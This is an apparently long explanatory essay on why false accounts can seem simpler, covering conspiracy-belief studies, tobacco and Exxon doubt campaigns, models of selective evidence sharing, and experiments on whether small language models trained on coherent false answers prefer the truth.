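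The plot is also easier to test. It implies that the alarm never fails on a night when the camera works, so a single such night would refute it. Four facts give six pairs to check, which is why Wojtowicz and DeDeo regard unifying theories as more testable. Supporters could reply that ordinary failures happen as well, but their account would then contain the whole ordinary explanation plus the plot.

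The totals change if believers blame the same group for further events. Claims 1, 6 and 7 can be reused, so their 6 bits count only once, while the other four claims add 8 bits for each event. If each event also brings a gain of 9 bits, the plot's deficit shrinks by 1 bit per event, and its total is shorter from the seventh event on. A hidden group could therefore be the shorter description of a long series of events even though it is the longer description of each event alone.

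There are two reasons to doubt that this often happens with real events. More people have to keep silent after each plot, so claim 6 can't realistically stay at 2 bits. More importantly, believers choose which events to include. In one city, four such failures will coincide by chance about once in 11 years, so someone who searches the records of a hundred cities should find about nine such cases a year even if there were no plots. A fair comparison has to include the nights on which nothing odd happened, and a theory built from selected coincidences does not cover those nights.

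The evidence that believers weigh explanations in this way is indirect. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which making people see illusory correlations in stock returns also increased their belief in conspiracy theories. Douglas and colleagues report that believers tend to overestimate how likely events are to occur together. But people do not always prefer unifying explanations. In a study that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants had to explain why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They preferred the explanation that she feared spilling polish on an antique rug to the one that she was obsessive-compulsive, although the second would connect this behaviour with many others. None of these studies estimated how much weight believers give each part of the formula.

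### Measuring conspiracy texts

Because language models compress text, the structure of the writing matters as well as the structure of the theories. Alessandro Miani, Thomas Hills and Adrian Bangerter compiled an 88-million-word corpus of conspiracy texts and mainstream texts on the same topics. When they analysed such texts as a network, they found that topics that have little to do with each other repeatedly occur together in conspiracy texts, which makes the texts highly interconnected (summarised in Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026, *Still very much dead and alive*). Individual conspiracy texts were also less coherent than mainstream ones.

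These two findings have opposite implications for how easily a language model can predict the text. If articles about vaccines and articles about banks name the same culprits, the repeated blame takes fewer bits to encode, as it did in the villagers' letters about the witch. But if an article jumps from vaccines to banks halfway through, the next paragraph is harder to predict than in an article that stays on one subject. We can't determine from the network analysis which effect is larger.

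Other researchers have measured how easy false news is to read. Benjamin Horne and Sibel Adalı reported in 2017 that fake news articles had simpler and more repetitive text than real ones. In 2022 Carlos Carrasco-Farré compared factual news with several kinds of misinformation, including conspiracy theories, across 92,112 articles. On average the misinformation was 3% easier to read and had 15% less lexical diversity (a smaller range of words). But a 2025 study of COVID-19 misinformation found that the false material was harder to read. False accounts are therefore not consistently easier to read, and the difference in reading ease that Carrasco-Farré found was small.

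Readability is a poor proxy for description length. The usual formulas count the words in each sentence and the syllables or letters in each word. Shuffling an article's sentences leaves its score unchanged but makes the text much harder to predict. A list of short words chosen at random would score as very easy, although a model could rarely guess the next word. A long chemical name repeated a thousand times would score as very difficult, even though it would compress to almost nothing.

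Lexical diversity is somewhat more relevant, because a model can exploit repetition. But simple measures of it fall as a text gets longer, since writers run out of new words. They also don't account for word order, so very different texts could have the same score.

Readability formulas also don't measure how much a text leaves unexplained. "The World Health Organization engineered HIV as a bioweapon" is short and fairly easy to read, but anyone who accepts it still has to explain why chimpanzees and gorillas carry closely related viruses. A better test of whether conspiracy texts are easier to predict than mainstream ones would be to train a model on equal amounts of each about the same events, then compare how many bits per word it needs to encode new texts of each kind.

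### Whether believers accept contradictory theories

Many conspiracy theories might follow from one very short rule, that whatever the authorities say is false. Such a rule would make believers' statements partly predictable even when the statements contradict one another. The best-known evidence for it is in *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012). Among 137 participants, the more strongly people believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more strongly they believed that somebody had murdered her. A second study, with 102 participants, found the same pattern for the beliefs that Osama bin Laden was already dead when US forces raided his compound and that he was still alive.

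Wood and colleagues saw this as a sign of a "monological belief system", a worldview in which conspiracy beliefs all support each other. Hagen (2018) criticised both the idea and the study in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*. He noted that Sutton and Douglas had come to see problems with attributing such systems to conspiracy theorists but had not acknowledged the problem with their own earlier work.

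A positive correlation between two beliefs doesn't require anyone to hold both. Suppose 80 people give both theories about Diana a 1 out of 5, meaning they strongly disagree. Another 20 people give the murder theory a 5 and the faked-death theory a 2. The correlation between the two scores is perfect, yet nobody agrees that Diana faked her death.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether something like this had happened. They ran four new studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and asked participants whether they accepted the official account of each event. Across everyone, belief in one theory had a correlation of 0.40 with belief in a contradictory one. Among people who accepted the official account it was 0.43, but among those who rejected it, it was −0.13. When one theory required a person to be dead and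 the other required the same person to be alive, the correlation among those who rejected the official account fell to −0.25.

The average ratings show why. In the British study, the 224 people who rejected the official account of Diana's death gave an average rating of 3.68 on a five-point scale to the theory that the government killed her, and 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death. But some pairs of theories were positively correlated among people who rejected the official account. In the Dutch study, such people were more likely to think that climate change does not exist if they also thought that it exists but humans do not cause it, with a correlation of 0.33. Both claims lead to the same conclusion about what to do, which may make their conflict easier to overlook.

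*How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* (Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković, 2019), an earlier study with 252 participants in Serbia, supports the same conclusion. Beliefs in two theories were positively correlated when the theories probably exclude each other, but uncorrelated or negatively correlated when they necessarily do. In interviews, some people who had given contradictory answers dealt with the conflict by keeping what they saw as the crucial content of both theories.

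In August 2026 Miani and colleagues reopened the dispute with a different measure, treating each rating as a probability. If two explanations cannot both be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so giving 0.9 to one and 0.4 to the other is incoherent. They scored incoherence as the distance between a person's pair of ratings and the nearest coherent pair. Unlike a correlation across a whole sample, this score can be used to judge each person separately.

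They applied the measure to 8,590 people from eight existing studies, including all four by van Prooijen and colleagues. Among people with a strong general tendency to believe in conspiracies, 58% were incoherent on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of the others. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability of incoherence at 3% for the weakest believers and 91% for the strongest.

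These figures depend heavily on how ratings are converted to probabilities. On a five-point scale, "strongly disagree" counts as 0, and each further step adds 0.25. Someone who strongly agrees that the government killed Diana and disagrees, but not strongly, that she faked her death gets a total of 1.25, which is above 1 and so counts as incoherent. Most people would not describe that as believing both theories. To count as coherent, anyone who strongly agrees with one theory must strongly disagree with the other, while a sceptic can give a much wider range of ratings.

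Miani and colleagues recognise that firm believers have less room to stay coherent, and their second study partly addresses this. They asked 469 Americans for probabilities from 0 to 100, so no conversion was necessary, and used invented events that nobody could have read about. In one, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears during a ski trip and returns after three days. Some participants judged two conspiratorial explanations, that her father had secretly held her to misuse public funds and that she had escaped from forced child labour. Others judged two mundane ones, that she had fallen from a cliff and that an avalanche had caught her.

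People more prone to believe in conspiracies were more likely to give two conspiratorial explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100, and their totals exceeded 100 by a larger margin. No such link appeared for pairs of mundane explanations. When the pair was a claim and its direct denial, stronger believers were more likely to give totals other than 100, whether or not the claim was conspiratorial. Miani and colleagues conclude that a conspiratorial worldview inflates both probabilities, and that believers also pay less attention to logic in general.

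The findings from 2023 and 2026 are compatible. Many people who reject an official account have a favourite alternative, but they may still give rival theories more credit than is consistent with believing the favourite. "The authorities are lying" is therefore a short rule that helps to predict which accounts believers will reject, but it is much worse at predicting what they will believe instead. A model that had learned only this rule could predict that a believer doubts Diana died in a car accident, but not whether the believer thinks she is dead. To predict that, it would have to learn the popular theory about each event separately.

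### When there really is a plot

None of these measurements can show that a particular theory is false. Suppose that, after the blackout, the police find messages in which two people arrange for the engineer to go home. If such messages are about a thousand times more likely to exist if there was a plot than if there wasn't, they add about 10 bits of evidence for the plot, which moves it from 5 bits behind to 5 bits ahead. The theory still has the same hidden group and seven auxiliary claims, but there is now evidence for some of them.

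Douglas and colleagues write that corporate and political elites have repeatedly conspired against the public interest, and that conspiracy theories help to expose them. Marsh and Kleinberg cite the campaign to free the singer Britney Spears from her legal guardianship as an example of a conspiracy theory that was not false. People who merely doubt an official account may also be right to divide their belief among several alternatives, as long as the probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

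A model that learned to treat every accusation of secret coordination as false would therefore also make coherent errors. It would have rejected an early and accurate claim that tobacco companies were secretly working together to make the evidence on smoking look unsettled. The reassuring public statements from those companies were false.

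## How manufactured doubt makes a clear finding look unsettled

Historians know an unusual amount about how the tobacco companies manufactured doubt, because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal papers public. By 2004, when the historian Allan Brandt testified for the US government against the cigarette makers, more than 40 million pages were online. In some of them, industry staff explain how doubt was supposed to work, which makes it easier to judge whether doubt is in any sense simpler than the finding it attacks.

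### The tobacco campaign

Doubts that smoking caused lung cancer were honest at first. The disease was almost unknown as a cause of death in 1900, but killed an estimated 4,000 Americans in 1935. According to Brandt, doctors and scientists considered whether X-rays were revealing cases they used to miss, whether people were living long enough to develop cancer, and whether cars and asphalt roads were to blame. Others suspected cigarettes, since yearly consumption had risen from about 49 per person in 1900 to over 1,300 in 1930. In 1938 the biologist Raymond Pearl found that smokers died younger than non-smokers, and a year later a German study comparing lung cancer patients with other people linked the disease to smoking. In Brandt's view, there was enough evidence by the late 1940s to worry doctors, the industry and the public.

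Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe how the tobacco industry responded to evidence linking cigarettes to cancer. Their account draws on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1952 Reader's Digest, which had the largest circulation in the world, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to fight science with science. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's John Hill convinced them that supporting research would serve them better than shunning it.

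Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, officially to support research on tobacco and health. In practice it mostly sought out and funded research that contradicted the case against cigarettes. In its first year it sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a similar body that the sugar industry founded in 1943.

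The most famous of the papers is a 1969 proposal for cigarette advertisements by staff at the company Brown & Williamson. "Doubt is our product", they wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the main author was probably Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, and the company later developed advertisements for Kool cigarettes with text about smoking and disease. The proposal is better evidence of the method than of what the company knew, because the marketing staff may have believed that cigarettes were harmless. A document filed next to the proposal gives the first objective as removing "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer" from millions of minds.

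In a May 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer called this a holding strategy. *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* reproduces a passage in which he says that the strategy had helped win important battles, but that the industry's position on public opinion had deteriorated and would get worse.

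Because the companies had never committed to an explanation of their own, they could easily change their position. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor says they were by then arguing in court that everyone had always known smoking was bad for people, though no one had proof, so smokers who got lung cancer had only themselves to blame.

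### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

Oreskes and Conway found much the same methods in the dispute over global warming. One of their main cases is the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank of Cold War physicists. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) write that these physicists and their associates deliberately misrepresented information to the US government to make the effects of fossil fuels on temperature look small and normal.

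In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists and managers at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. They found 16 forecasts of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models that company scientists had built or run. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade. Ten of the 16 were consistent with the warming that followed, and the number rose to 12 when the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. Company scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years.

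In a 2000 report, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. The report named solar activity, volcanic eruptions and El Niño as possible influences. In 2001 an ExxonMobil press release called the error bars on a well-known temperature graph "huge", although the uncertainty in the company's own forecasts was only about 21%. In a 2005 television interview, Raymond mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth.

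The sun, volcanoes and the Earth's wobble all affect the climate. Raymond's statements were misleading mainly because they left out how well the company's own scientists had predicted the warming without those factors. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, so their account of the company's motives calls for some caution. The company's forecasts, however, are easy to check against the temperature record.

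### Techniques that recur

Goldberg and Vandenberg compared five campaigns, by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute and its associates. They identified 28 tactics. All five campaigns used five of these, one of which was gaining influence over governments and laws. The other four, along with a tactic that four campaigns used, affect how the evidence looks:

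| Tactic | Campaigns | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting data, for example by picking favourable studies | 5 | Adds exceptions to it |
| Attacking studies for flaws that barely affect their results | 5 | Makes the evidence for it count for less |
| Recruiting respected people | 5 | Makes the doubts count for more |
| Calling studies "sound science" or "junk science" | 5 | Gives a reason to ignore unwelcome studies |
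| Blaming other causes | 4 | Adds rival explanations |

They argue that the five shared tactics are the most effective, but they counted how many campaigns used each tactic and did not measure its effects. They also chose campaigns that other researchers had already documented well, and campaigns that nobody has exposed may work differently.

Several of these tactics require no false statements. The tobacco industry supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The research was sound, as Weatherall and colleagues point out. The industry valued it because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame for lung cancer.

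### Whether doubt is simpler than the finding

The three-word claim "smoking causes cancer" explains why lung cancer became common after cigarettes did, why smokers die younger, why so many lung cancer patients turn out to have smoked, and why tar gives mice tumours. The rival explanations explain much less of this evidence. Better diagnosis could explain the rise in recorded deaths but not smokers' shorter lives, and traffic fumes don't explain why tar gives mice tumours. Anyone who rejects smoking as a cause needs a separate explanation for each kind of evidence, and also has to accept that it all points to cigarettes by coincidence.

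Here the true explanation is the simpler one, unlike in the blackout, where the false explanation was a single plot and the true one was four coincidences. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's terms, co-explanation favours the true account. A preference for explanations with few causes, like the one Lombrozo found in her students, should therefore make people less receptive to the doubts.

A campaign can weaken the advantage of a simple truth like "smoking causes cancer" by making it look more complicated. Smoking raises the risk of cancer without making it certain, so some smokers live to 90, and some non-smokers get lung cancer too. These cases are compatible with the finding but look like exceptions to it. Johnson and colleagues found that people's preference for a single cause is weaker when the cause doesn't always produce its effect. A complete account of lung cancer also has to mention other causes,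 such as asbestos, which makes it longer. A campaign can exploit this by telling people true facts about those other causes.

Like the accusation against the witch, the slogan "the science is not settled" is short and predicts nothing. Only its wording is simple, and the argument behind it is long.

Manufactured doubt might also be simple to predict as text. The sentence "the evidence linking X to Y is incomplete, and other factors may be responsible" can be used about cigarettes, sugar, weedkiller or carbon dioxide, so a learner could predict it with almost no information about the subject. But honest scientists write the same sentence when the evidence is incomplete.

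Some people seem to learn an even shorter rule, that science can support any position. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, uncritical news reports about tobacco "controversies" lead some readers who can't assess the studies to this conclusion. Someone who believes it can dismiss any finding without reading about it.

### Six reassuring studies out of twenty

Doubt can become the simpler account if someone controls which evidence people see. Suppose 20 research groups each run a small study of a real harm, and each study has a 30% chance of missing it. About six will miss it and 14 will find it. If a company sends a reader only those six, all the evidence the reader sees is genuine and suggests there is no harm.

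To measure the effect, suppose also that a study has a 5% chance of reporting a harm that doesn't exist. The table gives the number of bits needed to describe the results under each hypothesis.

| Studies the reader sees | If the harm is real | If there is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 17.6 | 61.0 |
| The six that missed it | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Those six and six that found it | 13.5 | 26.4 |

The true account is 43 bits shorter for all 20 studies, but for the six reassuring studies alone, the false account is 10 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the harm doesn't exist. The reader's only mistake is to treat these six studies as a fair sample. Someone who knew that the company had picked every reassuring study from a set of 20 could work out that the other 14 had found the harm.

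This trick depends on small studies. If each study were large enough to have only a 2% chance of missing the harm, there would be a 67% chance that all 20 would find it and the company would have nothing to send.

### A model of selective sharing

Weatherall and colleagues studied the same method in a computer model with many rounds of research. Scientists compare treatment A, which they know works half the time, with treatment B, which works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists know only that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B test it on patients and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to. All the scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

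The model also contains policymakers, who run no tests. They start out sceptical about B and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results but shows the policymakers only those in which B worked less than half the time.

In one version, 20 scientists formed a ring, and each tested ten patients per round and shared the results with two neighbours. By the time every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was better, the policymakers typically believed that A was better. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs were only slightly behind those of the scientists.

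In this version, B works for fewer than five patients out of ten in about 26% of tests, so once all 20 scientists are testing it, about five results per round wrongly point to A. On average, a scientist's result moves a policymaker's belief towards B by 0.29 bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A result that wrongly points to A moves the belief towards A by 0.88 bits on average. Each round, a policymaker who listens to ten scientists moves about 2.9 bits towards B because of them and about 4.6 bits towards A because of the propagandist. To move towards B on average, the policymaker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

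The propagandist is influential partly because policymakers may hear the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist, and count it both times. Weatherall and colleagues consider this realistic. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the results were otherwise similar.

Larger studies help much more. With 100 patients per test, about 13% of results point the wrong way, compared with fewer than 0.1% with 1,000 patients. Having more scientists can make things worse if policymakers keep listening to the same number of them, because the extra scientists mainly produce more misleading results for the propagandist to share.

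The propagandist can also run studies and hide the unwelcome ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that B is better, but 1,000 studies of one patient each would include about 450 in which B failed, and the propagandist could publish only those. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often more effective, as well as cheaper and less risky.

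Journalists can unintentionally have a similar but weaker effect by balancing their reports. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. In the model, when a journalist reports one result for each side in every round, policymakers still move towards the truth, but more slowly. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, the true account is ahead by 13 bits instead of 43.

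The policymakers in the model never ask why someone has sent them a result. Real policymakers can ask for a review that pools all the studies, or ignore results sent by tobacco companies. The model also can't show how much the campaign delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture and that the companies gave money to politicians, either of which could have caused delay. The model does show that selective sharing can mislead people who update correctly on every result they receive.

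### Selected facts compared with falsehoods

If true statements can mislead this well, lying may add little. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, tested this in a randomised experiment, using language models to write articles that presented their subject either positively or negatively. Some articles contained only selected facts from mainstream news reports, while others contained exaggerations or fabrications. The lies changed readers' feelings and opinions a lot, but no more than the selected facts did.

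*Truth Wins* reports seemingly more encouraging results from four experiments with a combined sample of 4,607. Messages their creators meant to be true were more persuasive and more likely to be shared than messages meant to be false. But this comparison doesn't separate a fair selection of facts from a biased one, and if true statements are more persuasive, a propagandist has more reason to use them.

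### When every sentence in the training text is true

A collection of text can mislead in the same way as the company's mailing. Suppose writers mention each of the six reassuring studies ten times, because a campaign keeps promoting them, and each of the other 14 twice. The text then contains 60 mentions of studies that found no harm and 28 of studies that found harm. A language model that learns from this text to complete "a study of this product found" will give "no harm" a probability of about 68%, although 70% of the studies found harm. No sentence in the text is false, so filtering out false statements would not correct the imbalance.

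Whether a sentence is misleading can also depend on when it was written. In 1935 it was reasonable to suggest that cars might explain the rise in lung cancer, but by 1965 the same suggestion would have been misleading, at least without the evidence about cigarettes. Without the dates, a model can't distinguish the suggestion of a scientist who had little evidence from that of a campaign that ignored a great deal of it.

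There is now so much text about the tobacco industry's campaign, including court rulings and histories, that a model is unlikely to take the industry's old pamphlets at face value. The danger is greater for disputes in which the archives are still closed. Journalists uncovered Exxon's internal memos in 2015, 38 years after Exxon's earliest forecast of global warming. A model trained on public text from 2000 could have learned that ExxonMobil's chief executive thought reasonable predictions were impossible. Its training data could also have included accurate forecasts by independent scientists, but not the confidential 1982 briefing in which Exxon's own staff gave managers an accurate forecast.

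## Models trained from scratch on true and false answers

In ordinary text, a false account differs from the true one in several ways at once, such as how often people repeat it, who writes it and whether it follows a rule. A researcher can separate these by training new models on artificial text in which true and false answers appear equally often, and changing only the pattern of the false answers. Krestnikov has done this in more than 500 training runs. The first version of the study, from March 2026, concluded that models favour whichever set of answers is easiest to compress, and many summaries still repeat this. The latest version withdraws the main claims because the score they relied on can make a model appear to prefer the truth when it doesn't.

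### Random and coherent errors

The training text consists of mathematical problems in multi-step arithmetic, factorisation, equations and derivatives, with worked solutions in English. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, and each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models have 3.5, 12, 26 or 86 million parameters and are built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

In one corpus the errors are random. The correct expansion of 2(x + 3) is 2x + 6, but the wrong solution might end in 2x + 5, and the wrong solution to the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In another corpus the errors are coherent, because every wrong solution of a given type follows the same false rule. The false rule for brackets subtracts 1 from the contents before multiplying, which turns 2(x + 3) into 2x + 4 and 5(x + 3) into 5x + 10. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore work out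 the wrong answer to a new problem.

Krestnikov tested each model on about 5,000 new problems, comparing the probabilities it gave to the correct solution and to one wrong solution. In the March version, a model's score was how often it gave the correct solution the higher probability. Against random errors, this score rose from 65% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Against coherent errors, it stayed between 44% and 51%, which is close to guessing.

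The explanation in the March version was that a model has to memorise random errors one by one, which makes the correct rules the shorter description. A single false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression gives no reason to prefer either. Evidence for this came from varying the number of false rules. With one false rule, the smallest model preferred the correct solution 47% of the time. With two, one chosen at random for each problem, the figure was 78%, and with ten it was 88%. Supposedly, a model with two false rules also had to store which rule went with which problem, which made the false answers take longer to describe than the true ones.

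### A score that flatters the truth

Suppose that half the solutions in a corpus are correct and the other half each contain one of ten equally common errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. Because the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, the model scores 100% on a test that compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Yet the model has no preference for the truth, and if it sampled answers from these probabilities, half of them would be wrong.

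The jump from one false rule to two has the same explanation. With one false rule, a model that copies the training frequencies gives the true and false answers a probability of 0.5 each, so its score is at chance. With two, it gives the true answer 0.5 and each false answer 0.25, so the true answer is always more likely than the false one it is compared with. A model could produce the jump without any tendency to favour short descriptions, and the latest version no longer treats the jump as evidence of such a tendency.

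The corrected score adds up all the forms the wrong answer can take:

corrected share = p(true) / [p(true) + p(false₁) + … + p(falseₙ)]

In the example with ten errors, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. The neutral value is 50% whenever correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, however many forms the errors take. A share above 50% means that the model gives the truth a higher probability than its frequency in the training text.

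The pairwise score still matters in practice. If a model always writes its most probable answer and the errors are spread across ten different wrong answers, users see the correct answer every time, because it is more common than any single wrong one. This protection disappears when everyone makes the same mistake.

### What the corrected share shows

Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter model has a pairwise score of 87.4%, an apparent advantage of 37 points over chance. Its corrected share is 59.0%, which reduces the advantage to 9 points. This equals odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the truth, or half a bit. The effect also appears on a second corpus at this size, but Krestnikov doesn't consider it established for the smaller models.

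The smaller models' shares are far below 50%, at roughly 12%, 22% and 36%. This probably reflects weak mathematics more than a bias towards wrong answers. A model that can't work out the answer spreads its probability over many plausible ones, and the corrected share compares the probability of the one right answer with the combined probability of all the wrong ones. A model guessing evenly among one right answer and nine wrong ones would have a share of 10%.

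Another test made random errors more common than correct solutions. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and one, two or four times with different errors. The share in the first column is slightly below 59.0% because this test used a different set of problems.

| 86 million parameters | One error per problem | Two errors | Four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from copying frequencies | 50.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
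| Corrected share | 56.3% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
| Corrected share, solutions of equal length | 57.3% | 40.9% | 31.4% |
| Pairwise score | 88.7% | 79.4% | 76.3% |

In every column, the model gives the correct answer more probability than its frequency would predict, and this advantage doesn't shrink as the number of errors per problem grows. With four errors per problem, the odds of the correct answer are more than twice what frequency alone would give. Even so, the model gives nearly two thirds of the probability to wrong answers, which the pairwise score of 76.3% doesn't show.

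Against coherent errors, the corrected share is between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model, so the false solutions do slightly better than the true ones. This is weaker support for the idea that simple falsehoods win than it appears, because most of the gap seems to come from the length of the answers. The false solutions are 0.58 characters shorter on average, and each additional character lowers the probability of the whole solution. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, which leaves only a small gap.

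If models preferred short rules, the truth should do better against a false rule that takes longer to describe. The study's most direct test of whether compression favours the shorter account used false rules of different description lengths. The truth's corrected share did not rise as the false rules got longer.

The truth's share depended on whether the model could predict which false answer would appear. If each error comes from a false rule picked at random from several, the model can't predict it. But the model can learn the choice of rule if it depends on a feature of the problem, for example if one false rule applies to odd numbers and another to even ones. When the choice was learnable, the truth's share fell below 50%. Krestnikov treats this result cautiously, because the corpora being compared also differed in other ways and it is still unclear why the share was below 50% rather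 than at 50%.

The study therefore supports the claim that training does not filter out a predictable falsehood, but not the stronger claim that training favors a shorter falsehood over the truth. For false accounts in ordinary text, this means that whether a learner can work out the next claim matters more than whether the account has few words or few causes.

### When the false rule is in the majority

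When the errors are coherent, the smallest model also favors false solutions if they outnumber true ones in the corpus. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model assigned a higher probability to the false solution for 72% of problems. This rose to 85% of problems when 70% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. Each of these problems has only one false answer, so the flaw in the pairwise score does not affect these results.

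A modest majority of false answers in the training text can thus lead a model to prefer the false answer on a large majority of problems. We would expect this from a model that copies frequencies, because if it gave the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem, it would prefer that answer every time. If most people who write about a subject share one misconception, a model that gives its most probable answer could repeat it much more consistently than people do.

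The pattern of the errors also affects what models write. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained on random errors got 79.5% of derivatives, 70.4% of factorisations and 61.0% of equations right, compared with 56.5%, 38.3% and 45.7% for those trained on coherent errors. Neither group could do multi-step arithmetic. These differences are larger than the 9-point advantage in the corrected share, perhaps because scattered errors compete with each other when a model has to give one answer. Below 86 million parameters, written answers are the only test that distinguishes the two groups.

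### Whether checking the answer helps

Counting should expose a false rule in arithmetic. An earlier version of the study tested this by adding observations to the training text. For example, the false rule gives 40 for 10 × 5, and a line below it reports a count of 50 items. When tested on problems without observations, the smallest model still preferred the correct solution only about half the time, probably because the discrepancy is regular. The false result is always too low by the first number, so the model can learn the false rule and the discrepancy together.

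Adding excuses for the false rule's failures did not change this. In one corpus, every failed prediction came with an explanation, for example that 5 is prime and so one must add the 10 once more. These excuses are like the auxiliary claims that believers add to a conspiracy theory. They make the false account longer, which should make the model less likely to prefer it. But on plain problems, which included no refutation, the model preferred the correct solution only 48% of the time, so reading many refutations of the rule had not made it less likely to use the rule there. These models had longer texts to learn from in the same number of training steps, so they may have learned less.

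In one setup, a model did prefer the truth to a single false rule. Krestnikov included a check of the answer in the solutions. Under the false rule 7 × 5 is 28, and dividing 28 by 5 to check the answer gives 5.6 instead of 7. The size of this mismatch varies between problems, so it is hard to predict. With such checks, the smallest model preferred the correct solution 70.9% of the time, compared with 44.3% when the same solutions stopped before the check.

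The score depended on the kind of check. Reversing the arithmetic raised it to 96%, whereas a check on tangent lines gave only 35%. The tangent check uses an approximation, whose error hides the error from the false rule. The overall score was lower in larger models, at 64.2% and 60.5%, but the latest version of the paper warns against concluding that checks work less well in larger models, because the pairwise score may decline for other reasons.

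Some false accounts in real text probably resemble the arithmetic and others the tangents. A wrong value for the speed of light would lead to errors in many other calculations, but few calculations depend on whether a secret group caused a blackout.

### From algebra to Wikipedia

To test ordinary prose, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and altered the names in a copy of each. Random substitution replaced each name with any other of the same type, so Paris might become Kumamoto. Coherent substitution used one mapping throughout, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. With coherent substitution, models preferred the original paragraph between 45.9% and 48.7% of the time, which was similar to the result for mathematics.

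The March version also reported that models preferred the original 71% of the time with random substitution. This result has an extreme form of the flaw in the mathematical results, because thousands of names could replace Paris.

The corrected share does not solve the problem here, because it is trustworthy only when errors take a few forms. In paragraphs with a single name, it compares the true name with an average of 2,764 false ones. Models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia text should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to far more than the probability of the right one. No measure in the study can show whether models favor the truth over random errors in ordinary prose.

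The work has one author, although the code and the results of individual runs are public. Most of it concerns formal mathematics, where a false rule can be just as definite as the true one. Impetus theory is almost that definite, but most folk theories and conspiracy theories are not. No company offers any of the models to the public, and DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, is about 7,000 times as large as the main model in the study. The work also includes runs with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, but they covered less than half of their training text, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models of that size.

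### Facts that follow no rule

In all of these experiments the truth follows a rule, so a model that has learned to expand brackets can expand a new pair without memorizing anything more. Many true facts don't follow a rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes facts that can be determined by rules from arbitrary ones, such as the title of an article or what someone ate for lunch and where.

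A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to record, whether the date is right or wrong, because there are 365 possibilities. Neither the truth nor any particular error is easier to compress, so a model can get birthdays wrong without having learned a false theory about them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

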